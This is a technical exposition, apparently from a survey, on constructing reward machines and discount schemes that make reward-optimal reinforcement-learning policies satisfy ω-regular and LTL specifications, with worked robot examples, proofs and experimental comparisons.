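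Rewards can also depend directly on numbers. In *Numeric Reward Machines*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024) reward a robot with −d when it is at distance d from its next target, or with a fixed bonus for each step that reduces the distance. These rewards can speed up learning, but the bonus can also change which behaviour is optimal. If two targets are in opposite corners, every move brings the robot closer to one of them, so it can earn the bonus forever by going back and forth. With a reward of 1 for arrival and γ = 0.9, the shortest path remains optimal only if the bonus is below 0.1.

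Signal temporal logic formulas put conditions on measured quantities and on the real time between events. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a robot that must eventually reach a region and, whenever it leaves the region after that, return within one time unit. Each departure starts a new clock, so the machine keeps a list of clock readings that can grow without limit. In practice, they cap the list and count any entry that does not fit as a failure.

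Their machine handles infinite sequences and aggregates rewards with a discount factor that depends on the machine's state. An accepting state gives a small reward r and multiplies future rewards by 1 − r, while any other state gives 0 and multiplies them by 1 − r². Non-accepting steps still reduce the total reward, but much less than they would under a constant discount factor. With r = 0.1, a robot that spends 100 steps in non-accepting states and then stays in accepting states forever earns 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, although it satisfies the specification with certainty.

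Bozkurt and colleagues therefore claim only that the return is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, and that a return of 1 guarantees satisfaction with probability 1. For any fixed r, a stronger guarantee is impossible. The discount factor never exceeds 1 − r², so the return equals an ordinary discounted sum with factor 1 − r² and bounded rewards that depend on the history. The impossibility proof for discounting covers all such rewards, however long the list of clocks grows.

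## Can a machine built for a given state space express every ω-regular objective?

A machine built for a given state space can express every ω-regular objective if it reads the agent's actions as well as its states. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by Le and colleagues, shows how to construct a reward machine with limit-average rewards from any deterministic Rabin automaton and any finite set of states and actions. The rewards depend only on the support, which is the set of transitions with non-zero probability, and not on the size of the probabilities. Le and colleagues first assume that the designer knows the support, and then build a larger machine that collects it during the run.

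### Where a run ends up

The construction starts from the product of the MDP and the automaton. An end component of this product is a set of states, with at least one permitted action in each, where the permitted actions never lead out of the set and can take the run from any state in the set to any other.

In the example of the robot with its hall, charger and wreck, the automaton for □◇b is in q₁ at the charger and in q₀ elsewhere, so the product has the same three states as the environment. The largest end component that contains the charger consists of the hall, with the actions *lift* and *wait*, and the charger, with all three actions. It excludes taking the stairs from the hall, because the robot could fall and would then never return to these two states.

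Under any policy, a run settles in some end component with probability 1. Some state-action pairs occur infinitely often in the run. If an action in one of these pairs can lead to a given state, then with probability 1 it does so infinitely often, so that state also belongs to one of the pairs. The run also keeps passing from each of these states to all the others, so the pairs form an end component.

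An end component is accepting if it contains a state from Aᵢ and no state from Rᵢ for at least one Rabin pair (Aᵢ, Rᵢ). With probability 1, a run satisfies the specification exactly when the states it visits infinitely often form an accepting end component. From any state in such a component, the robot can satisfy the specification with probability 1 by staying inside and visiting every state infinitely often. The highest probability of satisfying the specification is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

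This reduces any ω-regular objective to reachability, and the target of the reachability problem depends only on the support. Palasamudram and colleagues observe that the set of states from which the agent can succeed with certainty also depends only on the support, and that graph algorithms find these states efficiently. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses this fact for a harder problem, in which the agent must maximise the probability of one recurrence property while keeping the probability of another above a threshold. Its reduction to average rewards requires the largest end components but not the exact probabilities.

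### Why a reward for every accepting component fails

Giving a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component can fail, because the component may contain a smaller one that is not accepting. In the robot example, the hall with *wait* is such a smaller component. If every step in the hall or at the charger earns 1, a robot that waits in the hall forever gets the full average of 1, although it never charges.

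Le and colleagues avoid this with accepting simple end components, which permit exactly one action in each state. A run that follows these actions has no way to settle in a smaller component, so with probability 1 it visits every state of the component infinitely often. The robot has three such components:

- at the charger, wait;
- in the hall, take the lift, and at the charger, take the lift;
- in the hall, take the lift, and at the charger, take the stairs.

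Every accepting end component contains a simple one. Le and colleagues prove this by removing surplus actions one at a time, but a single pass also works. Choose a state v of the component that belongs to Aᵢ. In every other state, keep one action with some chance of bringing the run a step closer to v, and in v keep any permitted action. Then drop the states that v can no longer reach. The remaining states can all reach one another through v, so they form an end component with one action per state. It is still accepting because it contains v and no state from Rᵢ.

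### The machine for a known support

The designer lists accepting simple end components C₁, …, Cₙ that together contain every state found in any such component. If a state appears in several of them, the machine prescribes the action used there by the first one listed.

The machine's state is either the automaton's current state or ⊥, "stopped". The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins in a listed component, and 0 for every other step. If the robot is in a listed component and takes any action except the prescribed one, the machine moves to ⊥, where it stays and gives 0 forever.

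Suppose the list for the robot contains only the third component above. The machine then gives 1 per step as long as the robot goes up by lift and down by stairs. A robot that waits in the hall rightly gets no further reward, but neither does one that reaches the charger and waits there, even though it satisfies □◇b. The machine gives some good policies too little reward, and the proof has to show that it never does this to all of them.

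A run's rewards are 0 until it first enters a listed component, then 1 until it first deviates from the prescribed action, and then 0 forever. The stretch of 1s has no gaps because a run that follows the prescriptions stays in listed components. If Cᵢ is the first listed component containing the current state, the prescribed action leads to a state in Cᵢ, so the first listed component containing that next state has number i or lower. Since this number never rises, a run that keeps following the prescriptions eventually follows a single component forever.

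The limit average of a run is thus 1 if the run enters a listed component and never deviates, and 0 otherwise. The dominated convergence theorem then implies that a policy's value is the probability that a run under it has limit average 1. The machine's correctness follows from two inequalities.

1. **No policy earns more than its satisfaction probability.** A run with average 1 eventually follows one accepting simple end component forever. With probability 1 it visits all the component's states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts it. The probability of an average of 1 is therefore at most the probability of satisfying the specification.

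2. **For every policy π, some policy π′ earns at least π's satisfaction probability.** Let π′ copy π until the run enters a listed component, and then follow the prescribed actions. It earns exactly the probability that π enters a listed component. With probability 1, every run of π that satisfies the specification does enter one, because it settles in an accepting end component and visits all its states, including those of the simple component inside it.

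Together, the inequalities show that the highest value equals the highest satisfaction probability. As with the longest-gap machine, every reward-optimal policy is therefore also optimal for the specification. The proof doesn't use the sizes of the non-zero probabilities, so one machine works for all transition functions with the same support.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the list in every case. Le and colleagues write that they do not know whether such an algorithm exists. In a deterministic environment, an accepting simple end component is a cycle that visits no state twice and passes through an accepting state. Deciding whether a directed graph has a cycle that visits no node twice and passes through two given nodes is a classic NP-complete problem.

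They also give a variant that avoids the difficulty. It starts from the largest accepting end components, which standard graph algorithms find quickly, and takes only one simple component from each. A robot that enters a large component may have to travel to the simple one without earning reward on the way, but this delay does not affect the limit average.

### Collecting the support during the run

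If the designer does not know the support, the machine has to record it. Its state now has three parts: the automaton's state q, an on/off flag, and the set E of product transitions seen so far. For each possible E, the designer computes in advance a list of accepting simple end components, as though E were the whole support. An action the robot has never tried in a state has no recorded outcome there, so it cannot belong to any of these components.

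The machine starts with E empty and the flag on. It gives a reward of 1 if the flag is on and the current state is in a component listed for E, and 0 otherwise. After each step it updates the flag as follows.

| Transition | Flag before | Action | Flag after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, so the machine adds it to E | on or off | any | on |
| Already in E | off | any | off |
| Already in E | on | deviates from the component listed for the current state | off |
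| Already in E | on | any other | on |

The flag replaces the permanent state ⊥ because discovering a new transition can change the list. A robot that deviated from the old list may be behaving correctly under the new one, so each discovery turns the flag back on.

Suppose the robot climbs the stairs safely, comes back down the same way and then switches to the lift.

| Step | What happens | New transition? | Reward | Flag after |
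|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stairs, arrives at the charger | yes | 0 | on |
| 2 | stairs, back in the hall | yes | 0 | on |
| 3 | lift, busy | yes | 1 | on |
| 4 | lift, busy | no | 1 | off |
| 5 | lift, busy | no | 0 | off |
| 6 | lift, arrives at the charger | yes | 0 | on |

After step 2, the recorded transitions form an accepting simple end component in which the robot uses the stairs both ways. This component is false because the stairs can also lead to the wreck, but E does not yet contain a fall. If the robot kept commuting by stairs, it would earn 1 per step until it fell, which would eventually happen with probability 1. Recording the fall would remove the component from the list. The wreck gives 0 forever, so the robot's average would be 0, the correct value for this policy.

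After step 6, E contains two components, one with the stairs up and one with the lift up. The designer's list for this E needs to contain only one of them. If it contains the one with the lift, the robot can commute by lift from now on and earn an average of 1. If it contains the one with the stairs, the robot earns an average of 0 unless it changes its behaviour, even though it keeps charging forever. A robot that had used only the lift from the start would have left no record of the stairs in the hall, and would earn an average of 1.

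### Why the larger machine is correct

The same two inequalities hold for the larger machine, now for every transition function on the given states and actions.

For the first, note that E can grow only finitely often. After E last changes, the machine behaves like the machine for a known support E, so its rewards are eventually all 1s or all 0s. If they are eventually all 1s, the run follows some component C from the final list forever. We must show that C is also an end component of the true product.

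If the robot takes an action infinitely often in some state, then with probability 1 every possible outcome of that action occurs. So E contains every outcome of the actions that the run keeps taking, and none of these outcomes leads outside the states that the run keeps visiting. These states lie in C, which has only one action per state and whose recorded transitions connect every state to every other, so they must be all of C. C therefore really is an accepting simple end component, the run visits all its states infinitely often, and the automaton accepts the run.

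For the second inequality, let π′ copy π until the run first enters a state that belongs to any accepting simple end component of the true product. From then on, π′ follows one such component C. With probability 1, it eventually sees every transition in C. At that point, E contains exactly one action for each state of C, because the run had never visited these states before it entered C. Any listed component that overlaps with C must therefore use the same actions, so it must be C itself.

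The last discovery turned the flag on, and π′ never deviates from the list after that, so its average is 1 on every such run, apart from a set of runs with probability 0. As before, almost all runs of π that satisfy the specification enter an accepting simple end component, so π′ earns at least π's satisfaction probability. The robot would have to know the true support to follow π′, but the proof only needs π′ to exist.

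The proof also shows why E must record the automaton's state with each transition. Suppose a robot has to press a risky button once and then stay safe. If E contained only transitions of the environment, the first successful press would also count as a safe action after the task is done. The machine's list might then require pressing the button forever, and no policy could earn a positive average. The machine avoids this by recording product transitions, which distinguish a press before the task is done from one after it.

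### The petrol station, step by step

The example of the car that should visit a petrol station exactly once shows how the two machines differ. The automaton for this objective is in q₀ before the first visit, in q₁ after it, and in q₂ after a second visit. The product has five end components. Three consist of continuing on the road, one for each automaton state. The other two lie in q₂ and contain both the road and the station, though the published list omits the station from them. The only accepting end component is continuing on the road in q₁, and it is already simple.

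Suppose the car continues once, visits the station, returns, continues twice and then makes a second visit.

| Step | Place and automaton state before | Action | Reward, known support | Reward, unknown support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | road, q₀ | continue | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | road, q₀ | turn | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | station, q₁ | turn | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | road, q₁ | continue | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | road, q₁ | continue | 1 | 1 |
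| 6 | road, q₁ | turn | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | station, q₂ | turn | 0 | 0 |

The larger machine gives its first reward one step later, because the component appears on its list only after the car has taken the loop on the road. At step 6, both machines still give 1, since the reward depends on where the step begins. The smaller machine gives 0 at every later step. In the larger one, the flag stays on because the turn is a new transition, but the automaton can never leave q₂, where no component is accepting, so this machine also gives 0 from then on. If the car had continued forever instead of turning at step 6, both machines would have given it an average reward of 1.

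### How large the machines are

With a known support, the machine has one more state than the automaton, so the car's machine has four. It never reaches q₂ in this environment, because it moves to ⊥ when the car turns towards the station a second time. It therefore uses only three states, as many as the machine that counts visits.

The general construction is far larger. E can be any subset of (S × Q) × A × (S × Q), where Q is the set of automaton states, so the definition allows

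|Q| · 2 · 2^(|S|² · |Q|² · |A|)

machine states. For the car, with two places, three automaton states and two actions, this is 3 × 2 × 2⁷², or about 2.8 × 10²².

Most of these states can never occur. The automaton is deterministic, so s, q, a and s′ determine its next state, and only 24 of the 72 triples are possible. This leaves about 100 million machine states. In the actual environment, where every action has a fixed outcome, the machine can reach 28 of them, and the flag is on in all 28. A program does not have to write out the machine in advance. It can store the current E and compute a new list whenever E grows, at most 24 times in a run.

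The car's task does not need this construction. The three-state counter that gives a reward of 1 at every step while the count is one works for every transition function on these states, because its verdict changes at most twice. The record of transitions is useful for specifications such as □◇b, where no fixed number of changes is enough.

Nobody has shown that an exponential size is necessary. Le and colleagues mention the exponential size of the general machine and the automaton-like size of the machine for a known support, then conjecture without proof that "this size is minimal", which could refer to either. The conjecture can only be about the worst case, since a constant reward expresses □◇b in any environment where b labels nothing. A machine with a number of states polynomial in |S|, |A| and |Q| might still work for every ω-regular objective.

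### Why this does not contradict the result for abstract machines

An ARM fails on a patrol whose loop is too long for its memory. When the machine is built for a given state space, a longer patrol needs more environment states, so the construction produces a larger machine.

No ARM works in the environment with a waiting room, two chargers and a dead end, because the waiting room and the dead end have the same label. The new machine distinguishes them, so the patrol's value jumps as it should when the probability r of a safe return from the second charger reaches 1. Once the robot has gone from the waiting room to the second charger and back, and has also waited at least once, the recorded transitions form an accepting component, and every step of waiting earns 1. If r is below 1, the robot eventually enters the dead end. This new transition removes the component, and the dead end gives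 0. The patrol is therefore worth 1 if the robot can reach the second charger and r is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The machine must also read actions. Under Alur and colleagues' definition, the update rule reads only the next state, so the machine cannot record which action led to which state. A small change to the same environment shows that such a machine cannot express □◇b.

Suppose some machine of this type works for all transition functions. The waiting room has two buttons, red and blue. Let x be the best limit average at the first charger after a successful gamble, and z the best limit average in the dead end after a failed one. The start could also offer a choice between reaching either outcome with certainty, so x must be larger than z.

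- **Red is the right button.** Red takes the robot to the second charger with a small probability q and otherwise leaves it waiting. Blue leads to the dead end, and the return from the charger is safe. Pressing red forever satisfies □◇b with certainty, so it must earn at least x, or a likely enough gamble would beat it. When q is tiny, the robot spends nearly all its time pressing red in the waiting room. Among the finitely many cycles that the machine can go through while it reads "waiting room", there must therefore be one in which pressing red earns at least x on average.

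- **Red does nothing.** Red now always leaves the robot waiting, blue takes it to the second charger with certainty, and each return from there has a small risk of ending in the dead end. No patrol can satisfy □◇b, so the gamble is right even if its chance of success is tiny, and it then earns little more than z. But the robot can use the two buttons to bring the machine into the cycle just described, with a probability close to 1 if the risk is small enough, and then press red forever. This earns almost x, so the reward-optimal robot chooses the patrol.

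The machine reads the same sequence of states in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The machine of Le and colleagues can, because E contains no transition from red to the charger in the second case.

The answer to Open Problem 1 is therefore yes for machines whose update rule takes the action as an input, and no under the original definition taken literally. Kazemi and colleagues credit Le and colleagues with settling the problem, which is fair for the question as most people would understand it. A designer can also avoid the restriction by including the last action in the environment's state.

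### Nearly optimal policies and changes to the environment

The two inequalities also imply that if a policy's average reward is within ε of the highest, its satisfaction probability is within ε of the highest. For example, if the highest average reward is 0.98, a robot that earns 0.97 satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.97, and no policy satisfies it with probability above 0.98. The converse is false, because a robot that satisfies □◇b with certainty may earn 0 if it deviates from the listed actions.

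Alur and colleagues also consider letting the designer change the environment as well as the rewards. A program must be able to simulate the new environment by taking steps in the old one, without knowing the transition probabilities. In Open Problem 2, they ask whether such a reduction can turn every LTL specification into limit-average or discounted rewards while preserving optimality and without depending on the transition function.

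For limit-average rewards, the answer follows from the construction, because the product of the environment and the reward machine is a reduction of this kind, and every policy in it has the same value as the corresponding policy in the original environment. Here even Alur and colleagues' definitions allow the update rule to read the action, so the problem with the two buttons does not arise.

For discounted rewards, the answer is no, even with a changed environment. Take the fast and the slow route to the goal, with p = 0.8 and with q equal to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The new environment has finitely many deterministic positional policies, and at least one of them is reward-optimal for each q, so one of them is optimal for infinitely many of these values. The probabilities in the new environment depend continuously on q, and so do the discounted values, so this policy is also optimal when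 q is 0. But the policy it corresponds to in the old environment would have to take the slow route whenever q is above 0 and the fast route when q is 0, which no single policy can do.

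## Which translations work when something is known or assumed about the environment?

Le and colleagues' machine works for every transition function, but it is exponentially large because it records every transition that has occurred. Most other published translations add no memory beyond the automaton for the specification. Some of these work only if the designer chooses a numerical parameter well enough, and others only if the environment has a certain structure.

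### Rewards taken directly from a Rabin automaton

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, build the product of the MDP and a deterministic Rabin automaton and turn each Rabin pair (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) into a separate reward function that is positive in the states of Aᵢ, negative in the states of Rᵢ and 0 elsewhere. A learner maximises the discounted sum for each pair, and a graph algorithm then checks whether one of the resulting policies satisfies the specification with probability 1. They prove that the method finds such a policy if one exists, as long as the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

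*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) refuted this theorem with two small examples. In the first, the robot must settle permanently in either of two good cells and never enter a bad cell. From the start, *go* leads to each good cell with probability 1/2, and *rest* leaves the robot where it is. Going once and then resting succeeds with certainty. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the good cells. If the robot lands in the other one, the reward-optimal policy is to go again, which takes it back to the start or into the bad cell with equal probability. Whichever pair the designer uses, this policy succeeds with probability only 2/3.

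The second example has a single pair with an empty Rᵢ, so the method gives no negative rewards. The reward measures how often the good event happens. The reward-optimal robot takes the gamble whenever the gamble's success probability is above 1/2, even though another action satisfies the specification with certainty.

Choosing better numbers cannot fix the method. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) calls a translation memoryless if its rewards depend only on the automaton's transitions and on some parameters, which the designer may fit to the MDP. The rewards must rank policies by their probability of satisfying the specification, up to an error that suitable parameters can make arbitrarily small.

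An example with a hall between a kitchen and a lab shows why this is impossible for Rabin automata. The robot must eventually stop visiting the kitchen or eventually stop visiting the lab. The automaton remembers the current room and has the pairs ({hall}, {kitchen}) and ({hall}, {lab}). A robot succeeds if it shuttles forever between the hall and just one of the other rooms. A robot that tosses a coin in the hall every time to choose the next room visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1, so it fails. But both round trips start in the hall and take two steps, so the coin-tossing robot's value is the mean of the two successful robots' values, under both discounting and the limit average. It therefore receives at least as much reward as one of them.

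By the general theorem, a memoryless translation can exist only if the sets of automaton states that a run can visit infinitely often meet two requirements: a union of accepting sets is never rejecting, and a union of rejecting sets is never accepting. The Rabin condition fails the first requirement, as in the example of the kitchen and the lab. A Büchi condition meets both, because a union contains an accepting state exactly when one of the combined sets does.

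The proof relies on the paper's claim that, for the limit average, randomly mixing optimal positional policies gives another optimal policy. This is not always true. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, earning 1 for each step it stays in the same room and 0 for each step it changes rooms. Always choosing the first room earns an average of 1, and so does always choosing the second, but tossing a coin at every step earns an average of 1/2. The conclusion still holds in the example with the hall because both loops pass through the same state.

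### Ending the run at an accepting step

Büchi conditions avoid this problem, so later translations start from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Such an automaton has a first part without accepting steps and a second part that is deterministic. For ◇□b, it stays in the first part until it guesses that b will hold from then on. It then moves to the second part, where every b is an accepting step and any step without b means failure. In the product MDP, the guess becomes an extra action for the robot, which can learn when to take it. With suitable constructions, these automata cover all ω-regular objectives.

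Hahn and colleagues (2018) add a target state to the product. Each accepting step moves the run permanently to the target with probability 1 − λ; otherwise the run continues as before. The robot maximises the probability of reaching the target. This probability equals the robot's limit-average reward if it earns 1 per step in the target and 0 elsewhere.

A run that would have infinitely many accepting steps reaches the target with probability 1. A run with only k accepting steps should count as a failure, but it reaches the target with probability 1 − λᵏ. The translation can therefore overrate a policy but never underrate it.

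Suppose option A satisfies a recurrence specification with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes no accepting steps. Option B makes a fixed number of accepting steps and then no more.

| Probability of reaching the target | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Option B, 30 accepting steps | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Option B, 300 accepting steps | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
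| Option B, 3,000 accepting steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With 30 accepting steps, the robot wrongly chooses B at λ = 0.9 and correctly chooses A once λ is above about 0.926. With 300 accepting steps, it still chooses B at λ = 0.99.

The number of accepting steps before a failure usually depends on the transition probabilities. If a patrol ends in disaster with probability δ after each accepting step, it satisfies □◇b with probability 0, but it reaches the target with probability

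(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λδ).

For λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001 this is 0.91, so the patrol beats option A. For any fixed λ, the value tends to 1 as δ tends to 0, so no single λ works for all transition functions.

For a given MDP, Hahn and colleagues prove that every λ above some threshold works. Let f be the expected number of accepting steps that a positional policy makes before its run settles in a set of states that it never leaves. The policy's probability of reaching the target exceeds its satisfaction probability by at most (1 − λ)f. If this is smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best positional policy and the next best, the policy most likely to reach the target is also the one with the highest satisfaction probability. For option B with 30 accepting steps, f is 30 and the gap is 0.9, so any λ above 0.97 works.

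Both f and the gap depend on the unknown probabilities. Alur and colleagues raise this objection to parameterised reductions in general, because such reductions are correct for some value of the parameter but provide no way to compute it.

A designer can get close to the optimum by also knowing that the product has n states and that every non-zero probability is at least p. From any state, the run settles within n steps with probability at least pⁿ, so f is at most n/pⁿ. Choosing λ = 1 − εpⁿ/n therefore guarantees that the reward-optimal policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. But with only five states, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 1 − λ is 2 × 10⁻⁸, so a successful run would make 50 million accepting steps on average before it ended. No such bound guarantees an exactly optimal policy, because two policies' satisfaction probabilities can be arbitrarily close even if p is large.

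The parameter λ matters less if some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. A positional policy reaches the target with probability 1 only if it can never settle in a failing set of states, so every λ between 0 and 1 then gives the right optimum. A learner may still be unable to distinguish a failing policy from a successful one. With λ = 0.5, a run that is bound to fail the specification has reached the target with probability 0.999999 after 20 accepting steps.

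Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model with 41 states and one real decision. Action a leads to failure through a chain full of accepting steps, while action b leads to success through a chain with no accepting steps. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each. For small λ, the estimated values of both actions were equal, and the resulting mixed policy succeeded with probability 0.5. As λ grew, the success probability jumped to 1. The estimated value of action a reached its true value of 0 only at λ = 0.9999.

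### Two discount factors

A λ close to 1 also delays the reward. If the robot makes an accepting step every 30 steps and λ is 0.99, it needs about 3,000 steps on average to reach the target. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that learning therefore requires long episodes. They make the rewards come earlier by using a discounted sum with a "biased discount", which replaces the random ending with its expected effect. At each accepting step, the designer gives a reward of 1 − λ immediately and multiplies all later rewards by λ, instead of ending the run with probability 1 − λ and giving a reward of 1.

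*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a scheme of this kind. An accepting step earns 1 − γ_B and multiplies later rewards by γ_B. Every other step earns 0 and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1 than γ_B is. The reward machine for signal temporal logic described earlier uses the same scheme, with γ_B = 1 − r and γ = 1 − r².

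With γ = 1, the values would equal those of the random ending with λ = γ_B, but a learner could get stuck on a wrong estimate. A robot that waits in the hall forever gets no reward, so the Q-learning update only requires the value of waiting to equal itself. Any number satisfies this, so an estimate that starts at 1 never falls. With γ below 1, the value must equal γ times itself, so it can only be 0.

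The tradeoff is that delay lowers the value again. Suppose option A makes an accepting step every 30 steps when it succeeds, and option B makes 30 accepting steps in a row before it fails. The table uses γ = 0.99999.

| Value | γ_B = 0.9 | γ_B = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.999 | γ_B = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Option B | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Raising γ_B corrects the overrating of B, but if γ stays the same, it also undervalues A. At γ_B = 0.9999, a second gamble that succeeds only half the time but then takes an accepting step every time would have a value of about 0.5, higher than A's. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore require (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) to tend to 0 as both factors tend to 1. They prove that every positional policy's value then tends to its satisfaction probability, and that once the factors are close enough to 1, every reward-optimal policy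 is also optimal for the specification.

This threshold again depends on the smallest difference between two policies' satisfaction probabilities, which the designer does not know. The impossibility theorem for discounting shows that this dependence is unavoidable, because for any fixed pair of discount factors below 1, some transition function leads to the wrong choice of policy.

In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999. In one task, a robot had to reach a safe resting place on a grid without touching an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, it avoided the shortest route, which carries a risk of 0.2, and took a longer one that succeeds almost surely. In the other task, a robot had to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this task has 47 states and the product has 940. These settings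 were good enough for both grids, but under them a patrol that makes an accepting step only once every 3,000 steps is worth about 0.25, even if it never fails.

### Environments where the robot can always recover

A designer can also make an assumption about the environment's structure rather than its probabilities. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) considers robots that learn over a single lifetime, without being reset to the start. Such a robot can learn from its mistakes only if it can recover from them, so the paper assumes a communicating MDP, in which the robot can get from any state to any other.

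The example robot's environment is not communicating, because a wrecked robot stays wrecked. It becomes communicating if a mechanic repairs the wrecked robot with probability 0.01 per step and returns it to the hall. Commuting by stairs forever then satisfies □◇b with probability 1 instead of 0.

In any communicating MDP, a reward of 1 for each b is enough to express □◇b:

1. If some state has the label {b}, the robot can keep returning to it from anywhere. This earns at least some positive average g from every starting state.
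2. Consider a policy under which b stops for good with positive probability. After some histories, it is then almost certain that b will never hold again, and the policy earns almost nothing from there on.
3. At that point, the robot could switch to the policy that keeps returning and earn at least g. The original policy is therefore not reward-optimal.

Every reward-optimal policy therefore satisfies □◇b with probability 1. If no state has the label {b}, all policies are equally good. The counterexample that works against every ARM requires a dead end. There are none here, so a robot never has to risk losing b permanently in order to visit it often.

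The result is weaker for policies that are only nearly optimal. If the charger is on a loop of 3,000 steps and the robot cannot wait there, the best average reward is 1/3,000. A robot that never charges is within 0.0004 of that average, although it fails completely.

### Absolute liveness

The same idea works for other specifications if an unsuccessful prefix never invalidates a later success. A specification is an absolute liveness specification if it is satisfiable and adding any finite prefix to a satisfying sequence gives another satisfying sequence. In LTL, this means that φ is satisfiable and equivalent to ◇φ. A specification is stable if removing any finite prefix from a satisfying sequence leaves a satisfying sequence. A fairness specification has both properties.

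| Specification | Absolute liveness | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| ◇b | yes | no |
| □◇b | yes | yes |
| ◇□b | yes | yes |
| □¬f | no | yes |
| b at the first step, or c at some time | no | no |
| exactly one visit to b | no | no |

The fifth specification is a liveness property in the usual sense, because c can always happen later. It is not an absolute liveness specification, because a sequence that satisfies it only through its first step stops satisfying it when another step is added before it.

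In a communicating MDP, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness specification is either 0 or 1, because the robot can return to the start after a failed attempt and try again.

For absolute liveness specifications that a deterministic Büchi automaton recognises, the three-step argument therefore applies to accepting steps instead of b's. Whatever state the automaton is in, the robot can go back to the start and satisfy the specification from there, which earns a positive average. A reward of 1 for each accepting step is enough, and it needs no parameter. One such task is to charge at each of two chargers infinitely often.

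Persistence requires a nondeterministic automaton, which can get stuck after a wrong guess even though the robot is not stuck. The robot can guess differently in the next episode, unless it has only a single lifetime. The same problem affects specifications such as "settle at the charger or settle away from it". The automaton for this specification must commit to one option and can then never reach the states for the other, so the product is not communicating even if the environment is.

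Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action, which returns the automaton to its start state and leaves the robot where it is. The reward machine gives

- 1 for an accepting step,
- a negative reward c for a reset,
- 0 for everything else.

The product is now communicating, because from any pair of states the robot can travel to the start of the MDP, reset the automaton, and then reach every other pair in the product.

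Kazemi and colleagues prove in their 2026 article that if c is below some threshold c*, every positional policy on the product that maximises the average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The penalty has to outweigh the reward the robot can collect between resets. If every reset allows 30 accepting steps before the automaton gets stuck again, a robot that repeats this forever earns an average of (30 + c)/31. At c = −1 this is about 0.94, although the robot never satisfies the specification. The average is negative only if the penalty is larger than 30.

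In general, let p be a lower bound on the long-run frequency of resets under any positional policy that resets infinitely often. If c is below −1/p, every such policy has a negative average, while a policy that eventually stops resetting has an average of at least 0, so an optimal policy resets only finitely often. If its average is positive, it keeps making accepting steps forever after the last reset, and by absolute liveness nothing before that reset affects whether the specification is satisfied. If its average is 0, no policy can satisfy the specification with positive probability.

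So assuming a communicating MDP does not always remove the parameter. Because p depends on the environment, the designer again knows that a good enough c exists but not what it is.

The construction also depends on the restriction to positional policies. For ◇□b, take an environment with two states in which the robot can move or stay as it likes, and only one state, the charger, has the label {b}. The robot could see b for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, then for three, and so on. If it leaves the charger briefly before each reset, it violates ◇□b, but the resets and interruptions become so rare that its average reward is still 1, the same as if it stayed at the charger for ever. A learning algorithm that returns only positional policies never produces this behaviour, but the definition of an optimality-preserving translation covers all policies, so the construction does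 not meet it even in communicating MDPs.

The 2026 article also allows some states that the robot eventually leaves for ever under every policy, as long as it can travel freely between all the others. The specification must then be a fairness one. Absolute liveness is not enough. For example, ◇b is an absolute liveness specification, but b may hold only in a state that the robot has one chance to reach, and if the robot misses it, it can never satisfy ◇b.

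### Learning with and without episodes

Kazemi and colleagues combine their rewards with Differential Q-learning, an algorithm for average rewards. It estimates the best achievable average and measures each reward relative to this estimate. Known proofs that it converges require a communicating MDP, which is the main reason for the resets. When the automaton enters a state from which it can never make an accepting step again, their program automatically resets it and applies the penalty.

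They compared their method with Q-learning on the rewards of Hahn and colleagues (2018) and Bozkurt and colleagues (2019). In the first comparison, they never returned the robot to the start. For each method and task, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many tasks, neither older method found a policy with a positive satisfaction probability under any of the 200 combinations. On every task, the new method reached probability 1 with some combinations, though not with all of them.

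This comparison favours the new method because the older ones assume learning happens in episodes. In the second comparison, the older methods could return the robot to the start, and the experimenters tuned every method by hand. The table gives the average training time in seconds for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Product states | Kazemi and colleagues, no episodes | Hahn and colleagues, 2018 | Bozkurt and colleagues, 2019 | Reset reward c |
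|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 | −1 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 | −1 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 | −150 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 | −2 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 | −1 |

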